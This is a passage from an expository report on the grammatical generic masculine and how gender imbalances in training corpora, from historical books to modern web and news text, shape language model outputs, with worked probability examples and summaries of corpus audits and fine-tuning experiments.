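Trutkowski and Weiß also draw evidence from modern grammar. A German speaker can say "Hans ist Pilot. Maria auch" (Hans is a pilot, and so is Maria), but not "Maria ist Pilotin. Hans auch", which uses the feminine noun. The masculine can therefore include a woman in a way that the feminine cannot include a man. They nevertheless find "Anna ist ein netter Lehrer" (Anna is a nice teacher, in the masculine) slightly odd, whereas "Anna ist ein netter Mensch" (Anna is a nice person) is fine. They infer that the male meaning is basic and the generic meaning derives from it. Other defenders of the convention hold the opposite view.

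Old examples show that the generic reading was possible, but not that writers relied on it. Stevanovic (2023) proposes a better test, which examines every noun and pronoun for people in the full text of town law books from 1230 to 1540, along with passages that explicitly raise the question of sex. Legal writers need to be clear about whom a rule binds, so if they regularly wrote "man or woman" when they meant both, the masculine alone was probably not enough to make that clear.

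Müller-Spitzer and colleagues marked every word in their agency reports and magazine articles that a gender-inclusive rewrite would have to change, including the articles and adjectives that depend on a noun. On average, these made up less than 1% of all words, which is fewer than three words in an agency report of average length (266 words). The study was testing a claim that opponents of gender-fair language often make, that it makes German long and hard to read. The agency reports date from before 2021, when the agency dpa announced that it would use gender-neutral language, so they show unreformed news prose.

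The small share supports the view that inclusive German need not be cumbersome, at least in news writing. It does not mean that the generic masculine is rare where writers mention people, because most words in a text are not about people.

Official rules point both ways, and many of them target particular spellings rather than gender-fair wording as a whole:

- **German:** In 2023 the Council for German Orthography, which sets the spelling rules for schools and public offices, decided that signs inside a word, such as the asterisk in *Lehrer\*innen*, do not belong to the core of German spelling. Bavaria banned such signs in its schools, universities and state offices from April 2024, but still allows the pair form. Many German-speaking cities, on the other hand, have issued guidelines that recommend gender-fair wording.
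- **French:** Prime Minister Édouard Philippe told ministries in November 2017 not to use the abbreviated forms known as inclusive writing in official texts, and described the masculine as a neutral form. The same circular asked them to use feminine titles for women and to write *le candidat ou la candidate* in job notices.
- **Spanish:** In 2020 the Spanish language academy advised the government that the masculine plurals in the constitution already include women. Argentina's government banned inclusive language in the national administration in February 2024.

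### How old books become training data

Developers get old text mainly from libraries. A library scans its books, optical character recognition software turns the images into text, and a developer cleans the text and adds it to a corpus. Copyright restricts the use of newer books. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronologic*, a test of how well language models represent the past, that texts from before 1931 are readily available for training, especially in English, and that the supply is largest for the century before that date. The freely available part of the written record thus ends about forty years before the reform of English pronouns began.

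Some developers now train models only on historical text, mostly to study history without hindsight. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Institutional Books, a collection of digitized books from Harvard's library, supplies 97.7% of the tokens. British Library books add 1.7%, and the rest comes from parliamentary debates, scientific papers, court proceedings and smaller collections. Most of the text dates from the 19th century, after the grammarians Kirby and Murray and well before any organized reform of the generic masculine.

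Luo and colleagues clean the text by rejoining words split by scanning, discarding fragments that are mostly capitals or symbols, and deleting modern additions such as library stamps and web addresses. These steps leave the grammar unchanged, so a generic "he" stays in the training text as printed. They then check whether the model, TypewriterLM, reflects its period by measuring the probability it assigns to short descriptions of dated events. TypewriterLM assigns progressively lower probabilities to events after 1913. Llama 3.1, a Meta model trained on modern text, shows no such decline.

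Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) compared with TypewriterLM's 7.24 billion. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1930, but the data included some later material, since the model can name the American president of 1936. In Underwood and colleagues' test, Talkie-1930 identified the missing passage of a period text in 39.5% of cases. A model of the same size listed as "Talkie web", evidently its counterpart trained on web text, did so in 18.2%.

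These results show that historical models pick up the language of their period, so they would also be expected to strongly prefer generic "he". The evaluations do not measure that preference. Luo and colleagues test general reasoning and knowledge of events. Underwood and colleagues' 866 questions cover missing passages, writing in a period style, dialogue, knowledge, inference and declining to answer, with no category for pronouns.

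A researcher could compare the two Talkie models directly by giving both an opening such as "Any traveller who misses the last train must find" and comparing the probabilities of "his", "their" and "his or her". The researcher should test the models before post-training, which can reintroduce modern usage. Luo and colleagues restrict the answers in their post-training data to words from the historical source, except for pronouns and other function words. Claude, a present-day model from Anthropic, wrote the instructions for 1,000 of the examples.

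Such a test would cover only English for now. In *Lüshi-1840*, a paper on a model of classical Chinese, Liu (2026) reports that, to his knowledge, all earlier documented historical models are English. Liu also mentions a project that trained small models on five separate periods of English. Those models could show whether the preference for "he" changes with the date of the text.

### How much old books can explain

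General-purpose models also learn from old books, but a rough calculation suggests that, in English, these books can explain only a little of the masculine defaults in today's systems. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a corpus of that size contained as much historical text as Talkie-1930 was trained on, that text would make up 1.7% of it. With TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, the share would be 0.4%.

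Counts from American books give an idea of the effect. These books had two masculine pronouns for every feminine one in the 2000s and 3.5 before 1945. If the modern and historical parts of the corpus have the same ratios and use gendered pronouns equally often, adding 1.7% of historical text raises the overall ratio from 2.00 to about 2.02. Historical text would have to make up three quarters of the corpus to raise the ratio to 3. Web text may have a different ratio from books, but no plausible figure would make so small an addition matter much.

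Historical text could supply a larger share of the examples of generic "he", because it uses the form more often. If generic "he" were ten times as frequent per word in the historical part as in the modern part, that 1.7% of the text would supply about 15% of the examples. The real figure could be higher if a developer repeats books during training because they are well edited, or if the web part contains many copies of old texts. It could be lower, since many corpora may include far less than 260 billion tokens of historical text.

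In German, French and Spanish, the generic masculine is common in recent writing as well as in old books. The German press sample contains nothing older than 2006 and is full of generic masculines. A model trained only on news from this century would still learn to write *der Arzt* for a doctor of any gender.

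## How many masculine and feminine forms training corpora contain

Old books make up only a small part of a modern training corpus, so most of what a model learns about masculine and feminine forms comes from recent text. Researchers have counted these forms in several corpora. Counting them is fairly easy in English but much harder in Spanish or German, where the masculine count also includes every generic masculine.

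### Counting words from a list

The simplest way to count masculine and feminine forms is to use two fixed lists of words. In one pair of lists, compiled by researchers in 2021 to test English text generators, the masculine list has nine entries ("he", "him", "his", "himself", "he's", "man", "men", "boy", "boys") and the feminine list has their nine counterparts. A program counts the matches for each list and calculates the masculine-to-feminine ratio. "The doctor said she would call the boy and his mother" has two masculine matches and one feminine match, because "mother" is not on the list.

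The choice of list therefore matters. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used longer lists that add family words and titles such as "father", "wife", "Mr" and "queen". In the roughly 2.1 million requests and answers used for the first stage of post-training of OLMo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found 2,239,724 masculine and 2,412,130 feminine words, or 7.7% more feminine than masculine words. Some of these matches are unrelated to gender, since "miss" is also a verb and "pop" a kind of music. The lists also leave out compounds such as "fireman" and "businesswoman".

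A short list of gendered words catches many of those used in English, but in Spanish it would miss thousands of role nouns. Spanish speakers also usually drop the subject pronoun, and the possessive *su* can mean "his", "her" or "their". Italian pronouns pose the same problem. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translations, has annotators rely on the endings of adjectives and participles instead.

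Counting every masculine article or ending would not work, because the total would include nouns for things. German speakers use subject pronouns, but these are also unreliable for counting, because *sie* means both "she" and "they", and *er* (he) can refer to any masculine noun, such as *Tisch* (table).

### Letting a language model find the people

Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language*, replaced the list with a language model. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, one sentence at a time, along with five sentences that they had analysed by hand. The model had to do three things:

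1. Find all the nouns and pronouns in the sentence.
2. Decide for each one whether it refers to a person.
3. Give its grammatical gender, masculine or feminine.

The instructions excluded surnames. The team also ignored adjectives, whose gender usually follows the noun. It then dropped words that do not refer to people and divided the number of masculine words by the number of feminine ones.

In the invented sentence *La ministra habló con los profesores en la escuela* (the minister, a woman, spoke with the teachers at the school), the model should find three nouns. *Ministra* is feminine and *profesores* is masculine, and both refer to people, so the sentence adds one to each total. *Escuela* is feminine but refers to a building, so it is not counted.

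The method counts words rather than people. One of the five worked examples contains "Mi colega Sr. Allan Hofmann", where *colega*, *Sr.* and *Allan* add three to the masculine total for one man. The same sentence also contains *ciudadanos* (citizens), which counts as masculine, and *personas* (people), which counts as feminine.

To check the method, the team labelled 100 Spanish sentences by hand and tried five models on them. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of the words a model returned that were right with the share of the words it should have found that it did find. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 90.2%. It scored 84.4% on 100 sentences in Valencian, which linguists class with Catalan.

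These scores cover all nouns and pronouns, and in parliamentary text only about one in ten of those refers to a person, so the scores do not show how accurate the model is on the words counted in the ratio. The Spanish test sentences also came entirely from European Parliament proceedings, which are tidier than most web pages.

### The ratios in English, Spanish and Valencian

Derner and colleagues sampled four parallel corpora of English and Spanish. Europarl contains the European Parliament's proceedings from 1996 to 2011, and CCAligned contains web pages. Global Voices contains articles by an international network of writers, and WMT-News contains news for testing translation systems. The team drew two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each corpus. They counted gendered words in the English sentences with the nine-word lists and in the Spanish sentences with GPT-4 Turbo.

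| Sample | English words, masculine to feminine | English ratio | Spanish words, masculine to feminine | Spanish ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Europarl 1 | 32 to 23 | 1.39 | 541 to 136 | 3.98 |
| Europarl 2 | 38 to 26 | 1.46 | 587 to 149 | 3.94 |
| CCAligned 1 | 16 to 15 | 1.07 | 246 to 61 | 4.03 |
| CCAligned 2 | 15 to 14 | 1.07 | 254 to 56 | 4.54 |
| Global Voices 1 | 136 to 95 | 1.43 | 869 to 194 | 4.48 |
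| Global Voices 2 | 129 to 90 | 1.43 | 830 to 189 | 4.39 |
| WMT-News 1 | 200 to 65 | 3.08 | 797 to 132 | 6.04 |
| WMT-News 2 | 248 to 72 | 3.44 | 840 to 161 | 5.22 |

Masculine words outnumber feminine ones in every sample. The measured imbalance is about three times as large in Spanish as in English, but the team warns against comparing the two languages directly because the methods differ. In the first Europarl sample, the English lists matched 55 words, while GPT-4 Turbo found 677 references to people in the Spanish versions of the same sentences. The Spanish count includes *señor* and *presidente*, which open many speeches in the Parliament, but the English lists contain neither "Mr" nor "President".

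Some of the English figures are also very uncertain. The ratio for the first CCAligned sample is based on only 31 words, so the ratio in the whole corpus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.

For Valencian, Derner and colleagues used official bulletins and parliamentary records that developers had compiled to train a language model, Aitana-6.3B. They sorted the texts into three groups and drew two samples of 1,000 sentences from each. The ratios of masculine to feminine forms ran from 2.03 to 2.88, well below the Spanish ones. The lowest came from one sample of the parliamentary texts, and the other parliamentary sample had a ratio of 2.38. The team suggests that official Valencian may follow more inclusive conventions, but did not test this.

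### Generic and specific masculines in the same number

The main weakness of these ratios is that the method counts *los profesores* as masculine whether the teachers are all men or a mixed group. Derner and colleagues chose this deliberately, citing Spanish guidelines that prefer naming both genders and arguing that a generic masculine is itself a form of unequal representation. In *ConGA*, annotators also label such forms as masculine.

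The ratio of masculine to feminine forms is a reasonable measure of grammatical gender in a corpus, but it doesn't show what causes the imbalance. A corpus with 400 references to particular men and 100 to particular women has a ratio of 4. So does a corpus with 100 references to particular men, 100 to particular women and 300 to mixed groups in the masculine plural, although it mentions individual men and women equally often.

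Words with a fixed gender distort the ratio in the other direction. *Persona* (person), *gente* (people) and *víctima* (victim) are feminine whoever they refer to, and *miembro* (member) is usually masculine. Derner and colleagues report that such words make up 5.8% of the references to people in their Spanish samples, with 258 counted as feminine and 92 as masculine. Because there are few feminine references overall, those 258 make up almost a quarter of them. Leaving out the fixed-gender words raises the ratio across all eight Spanish samples from 4.6 to 5.9.

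To separate generic from specific masculines, Müller-Spitzer and colleagues labelled each masculine form by hand in their 2024 sample of German press texts. Of the nouns for people, 25% were generic masculines, 23% were specific masculines, and 8% were feminine forms with an ending such as *-in*. A count by form alone would therefore give about 6 masculine nouns for each feminine one. Without the generic uses, the ratio would still be about 2.9.

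These figures cannot be used to correct the Spanish ones, because they come from another language and leave out pronouns and pairs like *Mann* and *Frau*. Labelling by hand is also slow. Two student assistants worked on this small sample between December 2022 and March 2023. The team wrote in 2024 that software could not yet tell the two uses apart, and offered its labelled texts as training material for programs that might.

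Language models have improved a great deal since then, so an obvious next step would be to add a fourth task to Derner's instructions, asking the model to decide whether each masculine noun is generic. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) did something similar for a single English noun in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, which compares how science fiction and other novels use "man", "woman" and "person". Before drawing their samples, they sorted the occurrences of "man" and "men" by sense and removed those that mean humankind. Their method does not cover "he" or role nouns, where most of the difficulty lies.

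Another option is to count only named people, since a name always refers to a particular person. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fair Play in the Newsroom* for 1.8 million articles published in the left-leaning German newspaper *taz* between 1980 and 2024. Their software finds the named people in each article and assigns them a gender based on the pronouns that refer to them. In 2004, the year in which it found the most people, it counted 16,057 men and 7,523 women, or 2.1 men per woman. The generic masculine cannot have affected this figure much.

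The software also flags articles that contain a generic masculine, so it records the two patterns separately. But the flag does not show how many generic masculines an article contains, and the count of people leaves out anyone the article does not name, such as "two women from Bremen". None of these studies reports how many of the masculine forms in a language model's training corpus are generic.

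### The same sentences in different languages

Translations offer an indirect way to estimate how much grammar adds to the counts of masculine and feminine forms, because the people in a text stay the same when its language changes. *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023), a project by researchers at Meta, contains the necessary figures. It started from about 30 English nouns for people and relatives, such as "man", "mother" and "parent", which native speakers translated into 55 languages and sorted into masculine, feminine and unspecified. A word could belong to two classes. For example, Spanish *abuelos*, which means both "grandfathers" and "grandparents", is masculine and unspecified. The program counts the matches in a text and reports each class as a share of all words.

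Muller and colleagues applied it to three collections. FLORES contains sentences from Wikipedia-type sources and NTREX contains sentences from the news, both translated from English. The third was a sample of 100,000 documents per language from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average across languages, masculine words were more common than feminine ones in all three, by 12% to 25%. The following ratios come from dividing the published shares.

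| Language | FLORES (Wikipedia-type) | NTREX (news) | Common Crawl (web) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.52 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| French | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| Italian | 2.05 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| Spanish | 1.93 | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Muller and colleagues caution against comparing languages, partly because the word lists do not match exactly and partly because languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. Dividing one share by the other corrects for the difference in word counts but not for the mismatch between lists.

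The published shares for FLORES correspond to about 28 feminine and 15 masculine words in the English sentences, and about 28 feminine and 54 masculine words in the Spanish translations. The Spanish has nearly 40 more masculine words than the English but about the same number of feminine ones, although the sentences are about the same people.

Many of these additions are probably generic masculines such as *padres*, which can mean "parents" as well as "fathers". Others may come from translators who had to choose a gender. One English headline in the news collection reports that a shark injured a 13-year-old, and the Spanish version has *un niño* (a boy). The translator may have known the child's gender from the rest of the article.

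The German ratios are close to the English ones, but this does not mean that German has few generic masculines. German has neutral words for parents (*Eltern*) and siblings (*Geschwister*), and the list contains hardly any role nouns, so a generic *Lehrer* or *Ärzte* is not counted. Matching words without context also causes errors. Vietnamese *ba* means both "father" and "three", so the Vietnamese figures count some numerals as masculine words.

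### News, parliament and the web

The ratio varies a good deal with the type of text. News has the highest ratios in both languages in Derner and colleagues' samples. GENDER-GAP also found higher ratios for news than for its other two collections in English, German and French. In Lithuanian, masculine words were more common in the news sentences and feminine words in the web sample. Much of the news is about politicians, officials and athletes, most of whom are men.

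When a corpus mixes several types of text, the types that mention people most often have the most influence on its overall ratio. Derner and colleagues took the same number of sentences from each of their four corpora, but in English the news sentences contained 585 of the 1,214 matches and the web pages only 60. The English samples together have a ratio of 2.0, which drops to 1.4 without the news. Adding news to a training corpus can therefore shift its ratio noticeably, even if news remains a small part of the text.

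The Spanish ratio varies less between text types than the English one. The English ratio triples from about 1.1 in web pages to 3.3 in news, while the Spanish ratio rises from 4.3 to 5.6. One possible reason is that Spanish writers use generic masculines in all types of text, which would keep the ratio high even where a text names few men. The counting methods also differ, which could explain part of the gap.

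The German press study suggests that the meaning of masculine forms also varies with the type of text. Specific masculines made up 36% of nouns for people in the news agency's reports, compared with 9% in the magazines, where generic masculines were more common. The published shares imply that the magazines contain at least twice as many masculine role nouns as feminine ones, although the magazines refer to women slightly more often than to men. Counting only the role nouns would therefore give the false impression that the magazines are mostly about men.

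### Audits of large training corpora

The largest audited corpora are in English, and the audits look at occupations rather than all references to people. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for the first OLMo models. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in the sentences that name the occupation. Only 28 appeared more often with feminine than masculine words. The most feminine was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

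They also measured how far each occupation was from an even split. The average distance was 25 percentage points, or a 75–25 split in either direction. Construction jobs were 37 points from even and healthcare support jobs only 1. They also found a split of 61% masculine to 39% feminine in the smaller set of example answers for the first OLMo models.

Gadhia and colleagues' audit of the newer OLMo 3 data shows why a single ratio for a corpus can mislead. Feminine words were slightly more common overall, but most of the 284 occupations they checked were associated mainly with men. They used a classifier to label each mention of an occupation in the users' requests as "male", "female" or "none", based on the surrounding text. Both results can hold because words like "mother" and "wife" raise the feminine total without linking women to an occupation.

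Neither audit counts generic uses separately. Under Thaler and colleagues' method, "A chef should taste his sauces" counts as a masculine mention of chefs, and so does "The chef thanked him", where the pronoun refers to someone else. Gadhia and colleagues' classifier can avoid the second error because it uses context, but it would probably still label the first sentence male.

The audits also provide little information about languages such as Spanish and German, since less than 2% of Dolma is in languages other than English. The Spanish counts cover far less text, about 3 million words in GENDER-GAP's web sample and 8,000 sentences in Derner and colleagues' study.

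## How frequency in text becomes a default in a model

A language model learns which words are likely to follow particular other words, rather than the masculine-to-feminine ratio of its corpus as such. Its choice of pronoun for an engineer therefore depends mostly on what writers have put after "engineer" and after similar words. Generic masculines contribute to those probabilities in the same way as references to men.

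### From counts to probabilities

An invented corpus contains 1,000 sentences about "the engineer", each with a pronoun that refers back to the engineer. In 600 sentences the engineer is a particular man, and in 200 a particular woman. The other 200 are about engineers in general and use the generic "he". None of the sentences use "they", and for now the words before the pronoun look alike in all three groups.

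The model gives "he" a probability *p* and "she" the remaining 1 − *p*. Whenever the next word in the text is "he", training pushes the model towards "he" in proportion to 1 − *p*, the amount by which its prediction fell short. Whenever the next word is "she", training pushes the model towards "she" in proportion to *p*. With 800 sentences of the first kind and 200 of the second, the pushes cancel when

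800 × (1 − *p*) = 200 × *p*

which gives *p* = 0.8. At any lower value the "he" sentences push harder, and at any higher value the "she" sentences do.

Men make up 75% of the engineers whose gender is known (600 of 800), but the generic sentences raise the probability that the model learns for "he" to 80%. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Over the 1,000 sentences, the loss averages 0.500 for a model that predicts 80% and 0.507 for one that predicts 75%.

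The model could not work out from the pronouns that men make up 75% of the engineers of known gender. If only 200 of the "he" sentences were about men and the other 600 were generic, men would make up half of those engineers, but the corpus would still contain 800 uses of "he" and 200 of "she", and the model would still learn 80%. The German nouns *Mitarbeiter* (employee) and *Präsident* (president) come close to this case. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found that they are masculine equally often but generic at very different rates.

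Real sentences contain clues to whether a writer means a particular engineer or engineers in general. "An engineer must always" usually opens a general statement, while "The engineer, who grew up in Leeds," refers to a particular person. A model that used such clues perfectly would learn a 75% probability of "he" for particular engineers and 100% for engineers in general, because every writer in the invented corpus used "he" in general statements. Those statements would no longer affect the model's stories about individual engineers. A model can learn to write "they" or "he or she" in general statements only from writers who do so.

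### Temperature and the likeliest word

After training, a program still has to turn the probabilities into text. The simplest way is to draw each word at random according to its probability, so that "he" follows in 80% of cases. Developers often adjust the probabilities first with a setting called temperature, written *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two candidates, the new probability of "he" is

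p(he)^(1/T) / [p(he)^(1/T) + p(she)^(1/T)]

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probability of "he" becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, which here is "he". The next table compares the invented corpus with a version without the 200 generic sentences.

| Setting | "He" with the generic sentences | "He" without them |
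|---|---:|---:|
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 88% | 83% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 90% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the generic sentences reduce the share of "she" from 10% to 6%. If the program always picks the likeliest word, they make no difference, because it would pick "he" at 51% just as it does at 80%. Temperatures below 1 favour "she" wherever feminine forms are in the majority, as they may be after "the nurse". Temperatures above 1 narrow the gap between the two pronouns, and at 2 the probability of "he" falls from 80% to 67%.

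Generic masculines affect a model more when they are common. The German press sample from the previous section had about six masculine nouns for people for each feminine one, or about 2.9 without the generic masculines. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these odds. If a model learned the ratios exactly, feminine nouns would make up less than 3% of the nouns for people in its output at that temperature, compared with about 11% if the corpus had no generic masculines.

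In all these cases the output amplifies the imbalance in the corpus, but training did not cause this. The model learned the right proportions, and a developer can restore them by changing one setting. Training itself amplifies an imbalance when the learned probabilities are more extreme than the text, for example when the model gives "he" a probability of 90% after an opening that writers continued with "he" 80% of the time. This could happen if the model has seen few sentences about one occupation and relies on what it learned about others.

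Researchers can separate the two causes by reading the model's probabilities directly, before any temperature adjustment. They can do so by counting pronouns in finished text only if the program sampled at a temperature of 1.

### Words for people and words for men

Most openings never occur twice in exactly the same form, so a model has to apply what it learned from one word to similar words. Word embeddings make this possible, because words from similar contexts have similar lists of numbers. The usual measure of how alike two lists are is cosine similarity. To compute it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists:

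cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used this measure to test whether men are the default kind of person in English text. Their embeddings have 300 numbers per word and come from a May 2017 collection of 2.96 billion web pages containing over 630 billion words. "Scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 to "researcher", 0.204 to "smart" and 0.036 to "instead".

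The team compiled 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", along with 36 words for men and 38 for women. For each of the 30 words, they computed the average similarity to the men's words and to the women's words. Across the 30 words, the mean scores were 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women. Because the scores vary little, this small difference corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 0.465, roughly a medium effect. For comparison, the stereotype that links science with men and the arts with women had a *d* of 1.24 in earlier work on embeddings.

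Words for men were also closer than words for women to 538 personality traits (*d* = 0.286) and to 252 verbs for what people do (*d* = 0.264). The team then looked at the 145 traits that three raters agreed were stereotypically masculine or feminine. Words for women were closer to the feminine traits, such as "compassionate", than to the masculine ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. This fits the idea that English writers treat men as people who can have any trait and women as a special case.

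Bailey and colleagues then checked whether generic masculines in the word lists had produced the result. They removed "he", "hes", "him", "himself", "his", "man" and "man's" and the matching feminine words, then repeated the analysis (*Supplementary online materials*). The *d* for words for people barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.43. With a second set of embeddings, built by a different method, it was 0.76 after the same removal.

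The association between people and men therefore extends beyond a few ambiguous words in the lists to words like "male" and "gentleman", which nobody uses for people in general, so English web text is centred on men in ways that go beyond the pronoun. The generic convention may still contribute, because the lists kept "men" and "guys", which writers also use for mixed groups, and the corpus kept every generic "he". In "a citizen should know his rights", for example, "citizen" appears near "his", as "gentleman" does in "the gentleman took his hat". This shared neighbour makes the two words' embeddings more alike, even if "his" is on neither list.

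Bailey and colleagues suspect that masculine generics may strengthen the association, because speakers learn from them that men can stand for everyone. They suggest comparing languages with and without such forms, while accounting for differences in attitudes to gender. A more direct test would be to train embeddings twice, once on the original text and once on a copy with the generic uses rewritten.

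Another possible explanation is that the corpus refers to men and women at different rates. The team found no significant difference in frequency between the men's and the women's words, but they compared the frequency ranks of the 74 words, so "he" had no more weight than "laddie". The test therefore does not rule out a difference in the total number of references to men and women.

These embeddings give each written word a single list of numbers, so the generic "he" and the specific "he" share one list. Newer language models compute a new list for each occurrence of a word from the surrounding text, so they could in principle represent the two uses differently. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of one such model, shows that this does not always help. The study trained a Dutch version of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, and used a simple classifier at several points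 during training to find how the model's numbers separated male from female.

The model reliably interpreted Dutch nouns with a feminine suffix as female and tended to interpret generic forms as male. Clear cues in the sentence that the person was a woman did little to correct the male interpretation. The model was more accurate for men than for women, whether the sentence matched or contradicted the gender stereotype. The researchers attribute the pattern to the statistics of the training text and to the structure of Dutch, which marks women with a suffix but has no matching suffix for men.

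The models behind current chatbots are far larger than BERT models and use context much better, so they may not share the failure to use explicit cues. The engineer example still applies to larger models wherever the text contains no cue.

### Vectors for the German generic masculine

Researchers have to separate the generic from the specific masculine in the text before they can compare the two directly. Schmitz and colleagues did this by hand for German. They drew 830,000 sentences from news websites from 2010 to 2019, and about 30,000 of these sentences contained one of 113 role nouns. Four annotators marked each of these nouns as generic or specific, and the team replaced sentences that remained unclear after discussion. In a training round of 300 sentences, the annotators disagreed on only three.

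A program then predicted each word and grammatical feature of a sentence from the others, using a method based on a psychological theory of learning. It strengthened the link between two items when they occurred together and weakened it when one occurred without the other. An item's vector was the list of numbers giving the strength of its links to all the others.

The team treated "generic" and "specific" as grammatical features with their own vectors, like "singular" and "plural". The vector for the generic *Anwalt* (lawyer) is the sum of the vectors for the base word, singular, masculine and generic. For the specific masculine, "specific" replaces "generic". The vector for the feminine *Anwältin* is the sum of the vectors for the base word, singular, feminine and specific. The following table shows the average cosine similarities.

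| Comparison | Singular | Plural |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generic masculine and specific masculine | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Generic masculine and feminine | 0.934 | 0.822 |
| Specific masculine and feminine | 0.939 | 0.835 |

Schmitz and colleagues argue that a neutral form should be as similar to the feminine as to the specific masculine. In their data, the generic masculine was almost identical to the specific masculine and slightly further from the feminine than the specific masculine was. Gender stereotypes about a role did not help predict which type of form a vector belonged to. They conclude that reading a generic masculine also activates the specific masculine meaning, which would explain why participants in experiments think of men.

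Part of this result follows from how the team built the vectors. The generic masculine shares three of its four components with the specific masculine but only two with the feminine, so its summed vector would tend to be closer to that of the specific masculine whatever the texts contained. Schmitz (2024), in *Instance vectors as a window to (non-)generic role noun semantics*, identifies a related flaw in the earlier study. The vector for generic use correlates strongly with the vector for masculine gender, so all generic nouns may look too masculine. He adds that being generic is not a grammatical feature of the kind the method assumed.

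Schmitz therefore repeated the comparison without a vector for generic use. For each occurrence of a role noun, he averaged the vectors of the surrounding words, using windows of two, five and eight words. At every window size, the generic masculine was again more similar to the specific masculine than to the feminine. This is better evidence because the similarity comes from the words' contexts in real sentences. However, the similarity does not necessarily reflect meaning. In the singular, the generic and the specific masculine both follow *der* or *ein*, while the feminine follows *die* or *eine*, so articles alone may account for part of the similarity. Plural nouns would allow a cleaner comparison, since German plural articles are the same for all genders.

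Similar contexts give a language model few clues for telling the two uses apart, so the 80% in the engineer example is more realistic than the perfectly sorted alternative. But an eight-word window is very short, and current models can process whole articles, as human annotators do.

### Retraining on one-sided stories

Comparing vectors reveals associations but doesn't show how a model's output changes when its training text changes. To test this, Derner and colleagues gave additional training to three openly available models: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training stories in Spanish, Valencian and English.

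Each language had three training sets of 5,000 sentences. The male-biased set contained only stories about men, the female-biased set only stories about women, and the balanced set equal numbers of sentences from both. Their masculine-to-feminine ratios were roughly 100, 0.01 and 1, respectively. Training took fewer than 20 steps and adjusted only a small number of added parameters.

The team then had the original and the retrained models continue ten story openings in five separate runs. The openings ranged from a meeting of senior managers and a session of parliament to a hair salon and a wedding planning event, to balance typically male and typically female settings. The team counted the masculine and feminine references in the stories as it had in its corpora. The table shows the average ratios.

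| Language and model | Original | After male-biased stories | After balanced stories | After female-biased stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.38 | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.81 | 3.77 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.03 | 4.65 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.21 | 6.63 | 2.82 | 0.98 |
| Valencian, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.47 | 4.52 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
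| Valencian, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.77 | 5.90 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
| English, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98 | 2.31 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| English, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.49 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| English, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.01 |

In all nine cases, the ratio of masculine to feminine references rose after training on the male-biased stories and fell after training on the other two sets. Because the three versions of each model differed only in the stories they were trained on, the experiment shows that the gender balance of training text can change a model's output. The largest rise was in Valencian, where the ratio for Llama 3.1 went from 3.21 to 6.63, raising the masculine share of gendered references from 76% to 87%. In English the rise was only about as large as the variation between runs of the same model.

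The female-biased stories had a stronger effect than the male-biased ones in every row. For Llama 3.1 in Valencian, they cut the ratio to less than a third, while the male-biased stories doubled it. Training adjusts a model more when a word is less expected, which would explain the difference. If a model assigns a probability of 76% to a masculine word, each masculine word in the training text pushes it by only 0.24, while each feminine word pushes it by 0.76. The existing imbalance also explains why a short period of training on balanced stories moved the ratio towards 1 without reaching it.

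The near-parity after training on the female-biased stories is probably due to the short training. The stories contained about 100 feminine references for each masculine one, so a model that fitted them closely would write almost exclusively about women. The team kept the training short because many more steps made the generated stories repetitive.

The original models show no clear sign of amplification. Their Spanish stories had ratios of about 3, compared with 4 to 6 in the Spanish corpora the team measured. But the comparison is loose, because the models were trained on far more text than those corpora contain and the ten openings deliberately included typically female settings.

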